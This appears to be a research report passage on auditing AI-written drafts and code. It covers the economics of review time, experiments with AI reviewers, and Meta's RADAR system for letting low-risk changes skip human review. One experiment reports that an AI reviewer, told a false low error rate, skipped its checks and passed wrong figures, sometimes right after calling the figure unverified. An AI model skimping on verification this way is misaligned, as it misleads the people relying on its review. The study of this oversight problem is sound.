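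Prompts that make people stop and think have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds on people who checked AI-generated plans and drafts, some with planted errors. After adjustment for other factors, people who received "what if" questions were the most accurate. People who received prompts about assumptions, or both kinds of prompt, were less accurate than people who received none. The analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the order of the groups is uncertain, but the results give no reason to expect that every such prompt helps.

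In the research that Jain and colleagues review, showing people an AI's numerical confidence scores did not reliably improve their judgement of when to trust it, and sometimes made over-reliance worse. Expressing uncertainty in words may work better, and asking people how confident they are themselves can help. Explanations that set out the case both for and against an answer reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct advice. A confidence score can direct attention usefully only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which was true of Jain and colleagues' checker but not of the model in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

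Dividing the task into smaller parts helps with some material. Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into steps and ask people about the steps it was unsure of. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose by 25 points for reading long texts and by 10 for factual searches. It didn't rise for detecting deception, presumably because the steps concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

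No controlled trial of a checklist for reviewing AI-written documents appears to exist. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as the finding described earlier that developers agreed more about which patches were valid when they worked from the same list of requirements. A checklist can make sure someone looks up every citation, but people with a heavy workload may tick the boxes without doing the checks.

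None of these methods creates more time for review. He et al. recommend that companies plan review capacity along with output, set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. They also recommend tracking the code that people no longer read.

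## How much auditing is worth its cost?

An organization has to decide which AI drafts to check, and for how long. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo, offers a simple model of that decision. It counts all the work involved in minutes, including the time someone later spends dealing with an error that got through.

### The best checking time

Suppose a share *q* of drafts contain an error, and a reviewer spends *V* minutes checking each draft. The model assumes diminishing returns:

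**chance of finding an error that is there = 1 − exp(−V/κ)**

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of errors and a 10-minute check finds 86%. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and an escaped error costs *c* minutes later. The expected cost of checking, repairs and escaped errors is then:

**cost per draft = V + qR + q(c − R)·exp(−V/κ)**

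Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it lowers the last term by more than a minute. The last term falls at a rate of q(c − R)·exp(−V/κ)/κ, and setting that rate equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

**best V = κ·ln(q(c − R)/κ)**

If the result is negative, checking doesn't pay. This happens when *q* is below κ/(c − R).

For example, let κ be 5 minutes, *R* 10 minutes and *c* 600 minutes (ten hours). Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 10% do, it is worth checking each draft for about 12 minutes.

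| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Cost per draft, no check | Cost per draft, best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 6 min | 5.9 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 12 min | 9.5 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 60 min | 18.3 min |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 180 min | 25.8 min |

### Why better drafts may not mean fewer escaped errors

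The value of another minute of review depends on the chance that the draft still contains an error the reviewer hasn't found. A sensible reviewer stops when that chance has fallen to 0.85%, and reaches that point sooner with better drafts. If a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves eight minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape. The reviewed work improves only once the drafts' error rate falls below the 0.85% threshold.

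Making errors easier to find improves quality. If links to the sources halved κ, the best check at a 10% error rate would take 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and only 0.42% of drafts would go out with an error.

This result depends on strong assumptions: each draft has at most one error that matters, every repair works, there are no false alarms, and the reviewer knows the error rate and sets the checking time in advance. If the reviewer stops after finding an error, escapes are 0.84% at an error rate of 2% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors escape when drafts are better. The escape rate also varies under other detection curves. The model leaves out the damage audits can do to correct drafts, which would raise the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile.

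The reviewer must also care about the full damage from an escaped error. If an error takes up 600 minutes of the organization's time but only 60 of the reviewer's, the reviewer's own threshold for checking is a 10% error rate, and a reviewer who minimized personal effort would pass any draft below it unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which workers check too little even though they are neither biased nor careless. A tiny difference in a worker's ability to find errors can also move that worker from checking AI output to accepting it unchecked.

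### When a reviewer trusts the drafter too much

In the model, with the numbers above and a true error rate of 10%, a reviewer who assumes a rate of 1% saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but the extra errors that escape review turn this into a net loss of about 33 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to assume too many errors than too few.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The drafts were short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's official filing at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of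 briefs contained an error.

When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each level used 25 faulty briefs. The first lookup helped most, partly because the reviewer chose the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. Each later lookup added about 8 or 9 percentage points on average, so the evidence for steadily diminishing returns is weak.

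The reviewer then chose how much to check after learning the true error rate. The model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, the reviewer always checked every line, and no errors escaped because nine lookups were enough to find any planted error. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether better drafts leave the escape rate unchanged.

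In the main test, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and nine of the 12 faulty briefs (22.5% of all briefs) went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

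The errors escaped because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that would have exposed the wrong figure. Whenever it did, it corrected the brief. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and errors still escaped in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Requiring a minimum number of checks, or leaving the drafter's supposed record out of the prompt, would probably work better.

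These results come from one author, one reviewer model and a small sample, with the costs written into the prompt. They are not direct evidence about people.

### A cheap drafter with a reviewer, or a stronger model alone

Lijo also compared two ways of producing 20 briefs. In one, the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote them and Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. In the other, Sonnet 5.5 wrote them alone at high effort. Neither method left errors in the final briefs, but using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

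The reviewer checked every line of all 20 Haiku drafts and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. Haiku without a reviewer would have been just as accurate on this task, but nobody could have known that without first checking some of its work. The comparison could come out differently on a harder task where the cheap model made mistakes.

### How many clean audits justify skipping review?

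To decide whether to stop reviewing, a team needs evidence that the error rate is below its threshold. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *k* randomly chosen drafts are all correct is (1 − q)^k. Once this falls to 5%, a clean run would be unlikely unless the true rate were lower than *q*. The number of clean audits needed for 95% confidence is therefore:

**k = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q**

Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 consecutive clean audits, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Meeting the 0.85% threshold in the example takes 352. At 12 minutes each, those 352 audits take about 70 hours, so the rule suits only tasks that recur in large numbers.

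All 140 briefs that Haiku wrote in Lijo's experiment were correct, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Auditing in that scenario was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the team could have skipped the review. About 67 clean audits would have been enough to show this.

The rule works only if the audits find the errors. If they catch half of them, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. A team also can't keep restarting the count after each failure until it gets a clean run, because even a poor drafter will eventually produce one by luck. A clean record applies only to one drafter on one kind of task, so a new model needs its own audits.

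### Review time limits the time saved

Having a person read every draft limits the time saved, even when the drafts are excellent. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations compared AI models' work with that of other professionals. On 220 tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes, GPT-5 took about 4.5, and an expert took 109 to assess the result. Without that assessment, GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professional.

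The picture changes if an expert reviews each output and redoes the unacceptable ones from scratch. Let *H* be the time a professional needs, *M* the model's time, *A* the time to assess the output and *w* the share of outputs that are good enough:

**speedup = H / (M + A + (1 − w)·H)**

Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time, so *w* is 0.39 and the speedup is 404/(4.5 + 109 + 246), or about 1.12. Trying the model repeatedly before giving up raises the speedup to 1.39. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, which gives a speedup of 0.87, so using it would have taken longer than working without AI.

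If every output were acceptable, the speedup would still be only about 3.6, because reviewing takes more than a quarter as long as doing the work. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Using that rate in the formula with GPT-5's other figures gives a speedup of about 2.3, although GPT-5's 39% excluded ties. Halving the review time would then raise the speedup to about 3.4, nearly as much as making every output acceptable would.

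These are rough estimates. Many failed drafts need only a small repair, and reviewers at work may read faster than the experts who graded these tasks. But the formula assumes that reviewers catch every unacceptable output, and it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Of the GPT-5 outputs that lost to a professional's, other experts rated about 3% as catastrophic if used.

### More effort or more passes?

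A team can spend a fixed computing budget on one thorough review or several quicker ones. In the Django experiment described earlier, Claude Opus got most of its improvement from the move from low to medium effort, which roughly doubled the cost.

Extra passes also bring diminishing returns. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra review 110 faulty programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading flagged 10.7% of them, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%, compared with about 60% if the readings had been independent. The eight readings together also wrongly flagged 16.0% of correct programs.

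A model with stronger reasoning flagged 32.7% of the faulty programs and 10.7% of the correct ones with only four readings. In an exploratory comparison at four readings each, it caught about 11 percentage points more of the faulty programs than Terra did, with a similar false alarm rate. Choosing a better reviewer may therefore help more than repeating a weaker one, though a fair comparison would also have to match their costs.

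The reviewer's instructions can matter as much as extra passes. Telling the reviewer to "find what the visible tests do not cover" raised the number of faulty programs flagged in one reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. It also seemed to raise the false alarm rate by about 12.5 percentage points, and it did not clearly improve the revised programs.

Some faults would probably have been missed no matter how many reviews were run. Reviewers from three model families missed 57 of the faulty programs every time. For 44 of these, two AI raters judged that the specification didn't settle what the program should do in the case the hidden tests checked.

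Other experiments give mixed results on the value of extra reviews. *SWR-Bench* (2025) merged several independent AI reviews of the same code change into one report, which mainly improved recall. But in *Adversarial Review* (2026), a programming model revised its work once after review. It solved 77% of problems with one reviewer and 75% with two, a difference within the noise.

*Beyond Passing Tests* gives a more direct comparison because it held the number of model calls equal. The table shows the share of short Python problems that two models solved with a reviewer, and the share they solved by writing several programs and selecting one.

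| Calls | Stronger model, reviewer | Stronger model, best of several | Weaker model, reviewer | Weaker model, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 98.1% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 94.7% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| 16 | 94.2% | 97.7% | 90.5% | 87.0% |

The reviewer clearly helped the weaker model, and helped it more than extra samples did. Nearly all of that gain came within four to eight calls. The stronger model gained nothing from review and may have lost a little, which fits the earlier finding that audits help less when few drafts are wrong.

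### Which drafts should people review?

If people can check only some of the work, the obvious choice is the drafts most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste their time on errors they can't fix. They propose ranking drafts by:

**review value = risk of error × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review**

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and there was capacity to review 20% of the 720. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value each sent reviewers about 40% of the wrong answers. But after repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers were still wrong with the risk ranking, compared with 71.6% with the value ranking, because about 102 of the errors chosen by value were repairable and only 43 of those chosen by risk were.

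Despite this advantage, the value ranking left more harm unreviewed than the risk ranking did when errors were weighted by severity. It selected for review nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to correct from a table, but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The test involved no people, and its scoring gave credit only for repairs. A human reviewer who can't repair an answer can still withhold it, so risk may deserve more weight than this test suggests.

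Such a ranking requires knowing roughly where the AI is unreliable, which a team may not know at the start. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies how to learn this during the work by shifting human checks towards the tasks with the most remaining uncertainty.

### Meta's RADAR system

Meta uses risk to decide which code changes can skip human review altogether. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe its system, RADAR, which combines several checks:

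- Rules exclude sensitive code and sources of changes that Meta has not approved.
- A machine-learning model estimates the risk that a change will cause a production incident, a failure in a live service.
- An AI reviewer reads most changes. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, place every part of the change in a safe category, and find no sign of risk.

A change that fails any check goes to a person. The limits depend on who or what wrote the change. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the 5% with the lowest risk scores, while a change from a trusted automated source can qualify if it is in the safest 50%. Each set of instructions for Meta's AI coding agent must also have had no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people over the previous 60 days. This requirement resembles the clean-audit rule, but it provides weaker evidence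 because the record leaves out errors that nobody has noticed.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. After Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, the approval rate reached 60.31%. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and their rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. Median review time was 35% lower than with human review. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

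Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, so the low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. In the paper's illustration, the risk model can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging the riskiest 10%. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if no one reviewed any changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that conditions shifted during the rollout.

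A random sample would give better evidence. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends that people fully review a random fraction of cases, because AI errors tend to recur across cases and would otherwise go unexamined. If Meta sent some RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers at random, it could count the errors they caught that RADAR had missed.
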